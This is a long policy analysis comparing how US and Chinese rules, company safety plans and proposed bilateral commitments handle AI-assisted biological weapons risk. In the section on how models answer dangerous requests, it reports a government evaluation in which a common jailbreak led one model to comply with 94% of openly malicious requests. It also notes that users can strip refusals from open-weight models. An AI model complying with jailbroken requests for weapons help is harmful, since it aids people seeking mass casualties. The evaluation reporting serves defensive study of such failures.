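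The institute also tried to make the advice usable for open-weight models. Developers lose control of these models at release, so they do most of the work under the first five objectives, and the decision to release matters most.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had instructed NIST to write the guide, five days after the second draft appeared. NIST can publish voluntary guidance without such an instruction, but it does not appear to have issued a final version since the comment period closed on 15 March 2025. Developers can still use the draft, but it is not a settled position of the current administration.

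NIST completed a broader document, the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, in July 2024. The profile, which is also voluntary, adapts the institute's AI Risk Management Framework and lists easier access to CBRN information and capabilities as one of 12 risks. The others range from invented facts to environmental harm, so the profile's advice on weapons is much less detailed than that in AI 800-1.

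### The biosecurity section of the AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Its biosecurity section acknowledges that AI could give malicious people new ways to synthesise harmful pathogens. It makes three recommendations, none of which calls for action by model developers.

| Recommendation | Who would act | Effect on AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Make institutions with federal research funding buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers | Federal agencies that fund research | None, unless they buy such material with federal support |
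| Create a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers | The White House science office, with industry | None directly |
| Build and update AI tests related to national security | CAISI, security agencies and research institutions | They may receive requests for access to models |

The first recommendation uses the word "require" and calls for enforcement in place of suppliers' voluntary assurances, but it is still a recommendation to the government. A university does not have to comply until an agency writes the condition into its grants or rules, and a private laboratory without federal money would not be covered.

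An adjoining section of the plan recommends that CAISI work with developers to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks, including biological ones. This recommendation contributed to CAISI's testing agreements, which companies can decline. In practice, the plan's instructions on biology apply to officials, while developers are only asked to cooperate.

It focuses mostly on stopping attackers when they buy materials. This has a large advantage over advice about models, because screening can block a DNA order whichever model the buyer consulted, including a Chinese open-weight one. The new US rules on ordering synthetic DNA that *Science* reported in November 2026 suggest that officials have continued in this direction. But screening doesn't stop an attacker who finds a supplier that ignores it or who doesn't need to order DNA.

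The plan also encourages American companies to release open-weight models, arguing that these models help start-ups, businesses, government and academic researchers, and could become global standards. It does not suggest a biological test for such models before release. An American developer that wants advice on whether to release a model's weights has to consult NIST's unfinished draft.

### How the two countries' guidance compares

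| | Governance Framework 2.0 | NIST AI 800-1, second draft | AI Action Plan, biosecurity section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Terrorists and extremists obtain weapons knowledge | People misuse a model to help make a weapon | Malicious people synthesise pathogens in new ways |
| Main advice | Exclude sensitive data from training | Test the model and match safeguards to the risk | Screen DNA orders and build government tests |
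| Threshold for action | Five general risk levels | Set by each developer | None |
| Follow-up | Version 3.0, but no biological standard | No final version | New rules on DNA orders, and voluntary testing |

The descriptions of the threat are so similar that they could hardly explain the difference in measures. Brian Tse of Concordia AI made the same point about AI risks in general, telling CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on them but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised".

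TC260's advice on filtering training data suits an industry that publishes its weights, because it matters little that users can remove the safeguards if the model lacks the dangerous knowledge. NIST's advice suits companies that keep their models on their own servers, since they can add filters after testing and tighten them when somebody finds a way through. A developer that removed dangerous material from its training data would still need NIST's tests to find out whether the removal had worked. One that relied on filters added after testing could limit the damage from stolen weights by also removing the worst material before training.

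Neither government has stated how much biological help from a model is too much. TC260's five levels are general, and NIST leaves the limit to each company. The most concrete Chinese proposal is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It covers biological threats, among other risks, and proposes "red lines" that developers should not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. It is voluntary, and neither organization has power over other developers.

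China has kept its guidance more up to date. TC260 has revised the Framework twice in two years, while NIST has not replaced its draft in almost 23 months. However, the Framework does not yet give Chinese developers a usable biological test, and NIST's older text is still the better guide for a company that wants to design one.

The US draft, NIST AI 800-1, could also gain some indirect legal weight. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their safety plans how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If NIST finished AI 800-1, a company that ignored its biological advice would find it harder to write a convincing description. For now, a developer can reasonably say that the United States has no final national standard on the subject.

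## Company commitments and how models behave

Since neither government limits how much biological help a model may give, developers set their own limits. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have each published a safety plan with thresholds for biological weapons. Large Chinese developers have signed a set of general safety commitments, but three of the best known had not published a safety plan by mid-2026.

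State laws on catastrophic risk now require large developers to publish and follow a safety plan, but a company can make some of its promises in a different document. Anthropic calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) voluntary and says it addresses California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents. California's Attorney General may be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy.

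### Where four American companies draw the line

All four companies have a threshold for models that help relatively unskilled people make known weapons. Three of them also have one for models that help experts.

| Company | Help for less skilled people | Help for experts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Replaces the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse |
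| OpenAI | "High": gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat | "Critical": helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat without human intervention when connected to equipment |
| Google | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | No separate threshold |
| Meta | Spreads known medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill | Spreads high-impact weapons to skilled groups, or speeds up work on novel biological weapons |

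Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also adds a lower "tracked" level for models that could contribute to attacks causing significant but not severe harm.

None of these thresholds is numerical, so two companies could reasonably disagree about whether the inconclusive laboratory trial of 2025 models is evidence of "meaningful" help.

The companies also differ from the law on how bad an outcome must be to count. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A biological attack that killed 200 people would meet SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but not OpenAI's.

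The plans are more careful about the baseline, comparing each new model with more than just the one before it. OpenAI compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is a world with only the best models of 2023.

### What happens when a model reaches a threshold

All four companies can still release a model that reaches the lower threshold, but their own plans require them to add safeguards or keep the existing ones. OpenAI requires protection against misuse before it releases the model, and security controls against theft of the weights. Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Meta promises in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* to deploy such a model only if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

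Anthropic's September 2026 finding on CB-1, its lower threshold, is an example. A model at CB-1 could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to produce a known type of weapon. After such a finding, Anthropic maintains what it calls ASL-3 protections. These include filters at least as robust as its first constitutional classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and security for the model's weights. It can then sell the model. A CB-1 finding therefore describes what the model could do without its safeguards and does not mean that the product customers use is dangerous.

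OpenAI makes the strictest promise at the upper threshold, to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Anthropic promises to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to share ideas for detecting the threat with policymakers. It recommends that the whole industry secure the weights of models at this threshold to roughly level 4 of RAND's five-level scale, but says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own. Meta would continue development only if catastrophic risks were "within acceptable levels".

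OpenAI's models have reached a Critical threshold only in hacking. In August 2026, the company paused work on its Astra model that did not meet its new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold, and it released the model that month with stronger safeguards. The promised halt thus lasts only until the company decides that its safeguards are good enough. A model that reached the Critical level in biology could follow the same course within weeks.

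### How freely the companies can change their promises

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The company lists the changes publicly, including a revision in May to the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, so outsiders can see when a promise changes but cannot prevent it (Anthropic, 2026).

The biggest change came with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy in February. Anthropic had built the original policy on "if-then" commitments, such as introducing stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of ability in biology. The current policy separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's safety roadmap consists of public goals, which Anthropic says are "not hard commitments".

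OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Darth Sahara (2026) reported for a Russian technology site, in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ*, that OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team that month and divided oversight of biological risk and other dangers among other units. In November the company described its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk*, but it does not appear to have published a new framework by early December. The existing framework already lets OpenAI's leaders reject recommendations from the internal group that reviews safeguards.

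Google reviews its framework at least once a year and reserves the right to change its approach as it learns more. Meta reviews its framework on a similar schedule, and its chief AI officer or director of alignment and risk decides whether a model is safe enough to deploy.

### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI can lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

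Google considers competitors' models when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. It reasons that if a similar model with few safeguards is already public, releasing its own probably adds little risk. The public model could well be Chinese, such as GLM-5.2, which has weaker safeguards on biological questions. But GLM-5.2 trailed the best American models, so it would not justify weaker safeguards on a more capable model.

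Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. This is a serious argument against pausing all development unilaterally, but a much weaker one against biological filters, which burden developers less than a pause would and protect the public for as long as attackers have no equally capable alternative. Anthropic itself promises to keep its ASL-3 protections regardless of what competitors do.

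### The accounts that Anthropic closed

CBS News reported that Anthropic stopped scientists from using Claude for possible weapons research. The report is evidence that the company monitors users and acts on what it finds, as it promises in its policy.

It is weak evidence about how often people attempt this. A filter can mistake legitimate research for weapons work, and outsiders cannot check how Anthropic judged these cases. The company also cannot count the users it missed. The users were scientists, whereas the lower thresholds in all four plans are mainly about people with less skill.

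Federal law did not require Anthropic to publish the cases, and the state laws probably did not either. The developer of an open-weight model could not have cut off people running it on their own computers.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks companies to adopt internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight, according to the Associated Press. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord.

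These measures concern how a company governs itself, and none is specific to biology. An auditor could examine a company's biological safeguards if the company included them in the audit. On biological misuse, the accord therefore adds little to the safety plans, except perhaps a better check on whether companies follow them.

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force. Congress did not enact it, no agency has issued it as a rule, and companies face no penalty for leaving. A company that falsely told customers or investors it was complying could face a deception claim under ordinary law, but it could avoid liability by openly withdrawing.

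### What Chinese companies have promised

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed the AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China organised the commitments, in which the companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and support safety research.

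The commitments are voluntary and set no threshold for biological risk. A company could keep all of them without testing whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon. But they give customers and officials a reason to ask what a company has tested, and they make it harder for a signatory to deny that it is responsible for safety testing.

Z.ai made a more specific promise when, under its former name Zhipu AI, it joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, alongside the leading American companies. The signatories agreed to publish a safety plan that identified intolerable levels of risk and explained how they would keep their models below those levels. More than two years later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Z.ai had not published such a plan.

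### The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework

China's nearest equivalent to the American safety plans is the voluntary *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. Under the framework, a developer would assess a biological risk by considering together where and how people will use the model, who might misuse it, and what the model enables them to do.

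The result puts the model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** the developer can release the model and continue to monitor it.
- **Yellow:** the model has crossed an early-warning line, so the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control who can use it.
- **Red:** the risk is intolerable, and the developer should suspend development, release or both.

The red zone resembles OpenAI's Critical level, since both call for work to stop. The yellow zone is closer to the lower American thresholds. Shanghai AI Laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone for most of the models it tested.

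The method suits open-weight models because it takes into account how people will use them. A model that is acceptable behind a company's filters could move into a higher zone once anyone can download it and remove its refusals.

### Which Chinese developers publish plans and test results

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. It covered three Chinese companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and found no published safety framework from any of them. It did not assess other large Chinese developers such as Moonshot AI, Tencent and ByteDance.

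Z.ai was the most open of the three companies and the only one to answer the institute's survey. It had some measures for responding to incidents and limiting threats from internal use. Alibaba Cloud divides safety work between the team that builds its Qwen models and a company-wide security team. The institute's reviewers criticised all three for deferring to government guidance on the most serious risks.

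All three also received an F for risk assessment, a category that includes tests for dangerous capabilities. The grade averages several indicators, so a company that has run a biological test could still receive an F. But Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAISI have made more information public about the biological risks of Chinese models than the companies that built them have.

### How independent reviewers score the companies

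*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety plans of 12 companies, none of them Chinese, on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%. Companies could therefore make much of the improvement without new science, especially in governance, where the best practices together scored 75% and the median company scored 20%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues also warn that if companies measure risk against their competitors, the whole industry could lower its standards.

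The study scores what companies wrote, so a firm with good biological safeguards but a vague plan gets a low score. It mainly checks whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. Anthropic and Google have since published new versions of their plans, so the individual scores are out of date.

The *AI Safety Index* looks at practice as well as documents. Seven experts, including one based in Beijing, graded the companies on 37 indicators in six categories. The grades most relevant here are:

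| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | D- |
| xAI | F | D | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | C- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |

The three leading American companies are ahead in every column, but companies within each country also differ widely. xAI received a lower overall score than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous levels.

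None of these grades covers only biology. The "Current harms" grade, for example, covers privacy, watermarking and military use as well as tests of how safely models behave.

### How models answer dangerous requests

Direct comparisons of models are consistent with the grades for the leading companies. CAISI's finding on GLM-5.2 is the most relevant because it concerned biological questions. In an evaluation published in September 2025, CAISI also sent several models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, while the American models complied with 8%.

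The difference is very large, but the requests were not limited to biology, and DeepSeek has since released newer models. CAISI is also part of the US government, which regards China as a rival in AI. Its results deserve to be taken seriously, but they would be more convincing if a laboratory outside both countries repeated the tests and got similar results.

A refusal rate is also an imperfect measure of safety. A model can score well by refusing harmless questions, and a model that knows little biology may be safer than a knowledgeable one that usually refuses.

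### Whether binding Chinese rules have led to stronger safeguards

The available evidence suggests that China's binding content rules have not produced stronger biological safeguards than the largely voluntary practice of the leading American companies. A likely reason is that a Chinese provider can pass the tests used in filing without asking its model about a pathogen, while the four American companies have named biology as a danger they must test for.

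China's rules may have improved safety in other ways. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received better grades for current harms than Meta and xAI, and the Future of Life Institute attributes the Chinese companies' grades largely to their regulatory environment. This is some evidence that regulation affects how companies behave, even if it has not yet done so for biology.

But the comparison is not a fair test of the rules. The leading American models are closed and have filters. Foreigners usually test Chinese models by downloading the weights, but the filing rules apply to public services in China, which may have their own filters. The American companies may also be spending more on biological safeguards, and their plans have not been purely voluntary since January 2026.

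A better study would ask chatbots filed with Chinese regulators and American chatbots the same questions about harmless substitutes, in both Chinese and English. It would then test open-weight models from both countries without filters. If a Chinese company's public chatbot refused far more of the dangerous requests than its downloadable model did, the filing rules would be a plausible reason. If the two behaved alike, the rules would probably add little protection in biology. No such comparison appears to be public.

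## What matching US and Chinese commitments could rest on

In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would discuss AI risks and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither government has publicly proposed a joint promise on biological misuse. The quickest way to make one would be for each side to rely on its existing rules, without waiting for new legislation. That works only if both countries have a suitable rule, and the promise can apply only to the developers and models those rules cover.

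### What the two governments agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks soon stalled. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to a new round, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led an exchange in September, alongside trade negotiations.

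Days later, the presidents met in Washington and agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing calls it the "China-US AI Dialogue". War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes the Chinese account as also saying that the countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and notes that neither arrangement includes any means of enforcement or verification.

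The White House gave no starting date for the channel. It also did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to share, as the Greek technology site InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

Biology is not on any published agenda for the US-China AI talks. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists AI-assisted bioweapons among the dangers that worry both countries, but that is the newspaper's own description. The official phrases, "risks and benefits" and "misuse and abuse", are broad enough to include biology if either side raises it.

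The November meetings produced little that is public. Beforehand, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

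The most specific result concerned military uses of AI rather than biological misuse. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how that would work or how anyone would monitor it.

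The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that both sides had confirmed a round of talks between officials for the 27th, apparently of November. No other public report seems to confirm that date, and neither government appears to have published any results by early December. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

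### A promise to assess biological risk before release

In the United States, the best support for this promise is California's SB 53, which requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, and to publish a summary when they release a model. A similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. These duties are mandatory, but each company decides their content. At the federal level, biological testing by CAISI is voluntary, and no rule requires developers to run their own tests.

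The White House would therefore rely on state laws that the president has tried to limit and that Congress may replace. It could tell China what those laws require today but could not promise that they will last.

Article 17 of China's Interim Measures requires an assessment before launch, but no binding rule requires that assessment to cover biology. GB/T 45654-2025, the standard officials use in filing, does not mention biological weapons. Version 2.0 of the Governance Framework does mention them, but its advice is aspirational.

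Both governments could already declare that their countries require some developers to assess safety before releasing a model or opening a service. If the declaration specified biological risks, only the United States would have a binding rule to support it. China could fix this without a new law by adding biological questions to the tests that providers run before they file.

This promise also comes closest to what people around the US-China AI dialogue are asking for. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) argued that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system.

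### A promise that models will refuse

China has the stronger rule on refusals. Article 4 of the Interim Measures is a mandatory ban on content that endangers national security, which would very probably include instructions for a biological weapon, although the article names no weapons. The 95% refusal rate in GB/T 45654-2025 is voluntary, though backed by the filing process, and a service can reach it even if the test includes no biological questions.

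No American rule requires a model to refuse any request, and liability under federal criminal law depends on what people at the company knew or intended. The leading American companies block requests for help with biological misuse under their own safety plans, but state law can hold a company to a safeguard only if the company included it in the plan the law requires.

The US government could only describe what its companies do, while China could offer a binding rule that its officials may never have tested on biology. Unless Congress acted, a joint statement would have to use a verb that fits both, such as "expect" or "encourage".

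International law offers a somewhat firmer basis for matching commitments. Both countries belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which requires each member to prohibit and prevent the development and acquisition of these weapons on its territory. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to have laws that stop non-state actors from acquiring them. These obligations bind governments, and neither text mentions AI. But the two countries could present AI models' refusals to help with biological weapons as one way of carrying out a duty they have already accepted, which would be easier than negotiating a new principle.

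### A promise to report serious incidents

The September agreement already covers part of this promise. It is a political commitment that either government can drop, so it is voluntary in the same sense as a company's commitment. The agreement's value depends on what each government learns from its own developers.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own large AI developers to report such incidents domestically. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one informs the other.

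In the US, only state laws impose reporting duties. California's law covers few biological cases before someone has been hurt. Reports go to a state office, which may pass them to the federal government but does not have to. The White House could therefore first learn of a serious incident from the news, at about the same time as the Chinese government.

Chinese providers have a wider reporting duty. Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires them to report illegal content and users' illegal activities to the authorities, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The CAC also issued measures in 2025 on reporting and grading cybersecurity incidents, but these are much better suited to hacked systems than to chatbots that give users too much information about a pathogen.

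Suppose a company in each country catches a customer seeking help with a biological weapon and closes the account. The Chinese company would probably have to tell officials, who could then share the information with Washington. The American company would not have to tell US officials, so they would have nothing to share with Beijing unless the company volunteered the information.

Most of the examples experts give for the channel involve hacking. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computer systems. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson also includes deliberate attacks that use AI, which would include an attempted biological attack. The two governments would still have to decide whether an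 attempt that a company stopped counts as an incident.

| Promise | Support in the United States | Support in China |
|---|---|---|
| Assess biological risk before release | State laws: mandatory, with content chosen by the company. No federal duty | Security assessment: mandatory, but biology not named. Governance Framework: aspirational |
| Refuse help with biological weapons | No rule requires refusals. Company safeguards: mostly voluntary | Ban on content that endangers national security: mandatory, but general. Refusal tests: voluntary, backed by filing |
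| Tell the other government of serious incidents | September agreement: voluntary. State reporting duties: mandatory, mostly after harm | September agreement: voluntary. Duty to report illegal content and activity: mandatory, but biology not named |

### The exemption in Article 2

A Chinese commitment based on the Interim Measures would cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, because Article 2 limits the Measures to those services. The Measures exempt models that a company or university keeps for internal use or offers only abroad.

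The exemption makes sense for rules that mainly govern what people in China read and see. It lets laboratories experiment with models without filing each version, and it lets Chinese companies compete abroad under other countries' rules. But people can misuse a model for biological harm wherever they live, and a Chinese commitment that applied only within China would leave out most of the people the US government wants to protect.

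### A Chinese open-weight model downloaded abroad

China's Interim Measures don't apply when a Chinese company publishes a model's weights and someone in the United States downloads them. The American state laws treat publishing weights as deployment, but they cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Published figures suggest that leading Chinese models have been far below that threshold. A common estimate of training compute multiplies six by the number of parameters active at any one time, and then by the number of tokens in the training data. Using the figures that the developers themselves reported:

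- **DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024):** 6 x 37 billion x 14.8 trillion = about 3.3 x 10^24, or 3.3% of the threshold.
- **Kimi K2 (July 2025):** 6 x 32 billion x 15.5 trillion = about 3.0 x 10^24, or 3.0%.
- **GLM-5 (February 2026):** 6 x 40 billion x 28.5 trillion = about 6.8 x 10^24, or 6.8%.

Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V3, 3.4 x 10^24, is almost the same. These estimates leave out later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which the state laws also count. But for GLM-5 to cross the threshold, that later training would have had to use nearly 14 times as much computation as the model's estimate already includes. Newer models such as Kimi K3 may have used more, so each would need its own estimate.

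Some companies, such as Alibaba, earn far more than the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large" under the state laws, but those laws would apply to such a company only if it also trained a model above the computing threshold. Even then, a state might struggle to collect a penalty from a company with few assets in the United States.

A capable model can still be far below the threshold. CAISI found GLM-5.2, a later model in the same series as GLM-5, about as capable overall as GPT-5.2. If it was trained at a similar scale to GLM-5, neither country's rules on developers would require anyone to assess its biological risk before publishing the weights.

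### A model used only inside the company

Article 2 exempts a Chinese company that keeps its best model for its own researchers. A promise to assess models "before release" would not cover that model either. Employees could still misuse it, or someone could steal it.

The state laws require large developers to assess catastrophic risk from using frontier models internally and to send summaries to state officials. The United States could therefore back a promise on internal models with a mandatory rule, at least in California now and in New York and Illinois from January. China has no matching rule on internal use.

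### A service offered to foreigners

A Chinese company that offers a chatbot only outside mainland China does not have to file it under the Interim Measures. If the company also runs a similar service on the mainland, it must file that one, and foreign users may benefit from the same safeguards. But the Measures do not require the company to keep those safeguards in the foreign version.

California's duties depend mainly on the developer and the model, so an American company cannot avoid them by selling only to customers in Europe or Asia. But the states can do little about a Chinese service that Americans use if the model behind it falls below the computing threshold.

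| Case | Interim Measures | US state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese weights downloaded abroad | Do not apply | Apply only above 10^26 operations |
| Model used only inside the company | Do not apply | Apply to large developers |
| Service offered only to foreigners | Do not apply | Apply if the developer and model are covered |

China could avoid the limits of Article 2 by relying on company commitments, which are not restricted to services in mainland China. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed how they were carrying out the AI Safety Commitments, giving 43 examples on subjects such as safety teams, red-teaming and emergency response. Beijing would have to choose between a binding promise that protects only people in China and a voluntary one that could also cover open weights and foreign users but from which any company could withdraw.

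### The case for matching commitments

The fullest Chinese argument for such commitments is in *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), a collection of six essays on the misuse of AI by non-state actors. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published it in March, after discussions in Munich with Brookings and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation organisation. Scholars at several Chinese universities wrote the essays, which do not state government policy.

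Qi Haotian of Peking University makes the proposal that best fits biological misuse. He wants the two countries to begin with small, separate steps, each aimed at a specific danger. For example, both could adopt basic safeguards in parallel, such as guardrails on what models say about chemistry and biology. He also suggests limited technical exchanges between regulators and research institutes, and joint discussion of scenarios through unofficial channels. With parallel steps, neither side would have to sign a treaty or accept the other's political values.

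Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at the Tsinghua centre, compares the problem to nuclear proliferation. Governments kept nuclear weapons from terrorists largely by controlling scarce materials and by making each state responsible for the companies and people on its territory. AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, so he thinks controls should focus on the most dangerous uses. He also warns that people could evade a bilateral agreement by moving to countries with weaker rules, and wants the United States and China to take any agreement to the United Nations.

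Lu Chuanying of Tongji University goes further, proposing joint tests of advanced models, mutual recognition of testing standards and, eventually, a binding agreement with minimum rules for reviewing open-weight models. Joint tests could build on what CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory already do, but a binding agreement would require both countries to pass rules that neither has.

Support also comes from Americans who take part in unofficial talks. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), an interview with R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in one such dialogue, discusses biological risk as a concern both sides share.

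### Whether both sides fear the same thing

One objection is that the two governments want protection from different things. China's binding rules grew out of controls on public opinion, while the American state laws address disasters and the Trump administration has concentrated on hacking. A shared phrase such as "AI safety" could hide these differences.

Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, finds broad agreement that weapons risks are unlikely but extremely serious. She finds continuing disagreement about whether to judge risk by people's intentions or by the effects on society as a whole. She also thinks the recent habit of treating AI as a national security matter has made cooperation harder.

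The best approach is to limit the commitments to biological misuse. Neither government wants terrorists to have biological weapons, and their guidance documents describe the danger in very similar terms. Zheng writes that a promise about misuse would not limit how capable either country's models become. The two governments would still have to agree on how much help from a model is too much, which neither has yet decided for itself.

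### Whether open weights defeat the promise

Users can remove refusals from open-weight models, so Americans may regard a Chinese promise on refusals as empty. China may regard any limit on open weights as an attempt to hold back its companies, a concern reflected in Qi's condition that cooperation must be compatible with economic development. The US government also encourages its own companies to release open-weight models, so it would not welcome a strict rule either.

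Xiao proposes deciding which of a model's abilities are safe to publish, rather than whether the whole model should be open or closed. Developers could release ordinary abilities freely but restrict models with demonstrated CBRN capabilities. Before publishing weights, they would test how non-experts might misuse the model and bring in outside specialists, including biosecurity experts. They could start with limited access and delay publication if the results were worrying. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants states to make domestic developers responsible for continuing to supervise their open models.

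Xiao's proposal is much stronger than Sun's, because a developer can test a model before publication but has little control over copies afterwards. It also makes the promise on assessment more important than the one on refusals. However, it requires someone with the authority to block publication. China would probably need a new rule covering publication itself to create that authority, and US state laws leave the decision to the company.

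### Whether rivals can trust each other enough

Relations worsened during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship allows.

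In an incident report, a government might have to reveal what a leading model can do or how its safeguards failed in order to explain how a customer nearly obtained help with a weapon. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

Chow reports that former US officials reply that talks serve American interests even without trust, because Washington learns about some of China's advances and weaknesses. Beijing gets the same benefit from talks. War on the Rocks compares the arrangements to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that rivals took to avoid misunderstandings. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency.

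These arguments support keeping the channel open more strongly than they support relying on it. In a first message about a biological incident, one side could tell the other that the incident has occurred, whether it could cross borders, and whom to call. That side could leave out the model's answers and most technical details.

### Whether anyone could check

The September agreement has no verification, and a government that broke a promise on biological misuse might never be found out. How serious this is depends on what the government promised.

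A commitment to make models refuse dangerous requests would be the easiest to check. Either government can download the other country's open-weight models and test them, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 and Shanghai AI Laboratory did with foreign models. They can also test public chatbots with harmless substitutes for dangerous requests. The two sides could agree on the test method in advance so that neither could dismiss a bad result as propaganda.

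Commitments would be harder to base on assessments, because American developers publish summaries of their results while Chinese filings are confidential. An outsider can test a released model and judge whether the developer should have found a problem, but cannot tell from this whether the developer looked for one. If China published even a short statement that a filed service had passed a biological test, the two countries' records would be easier to compare.

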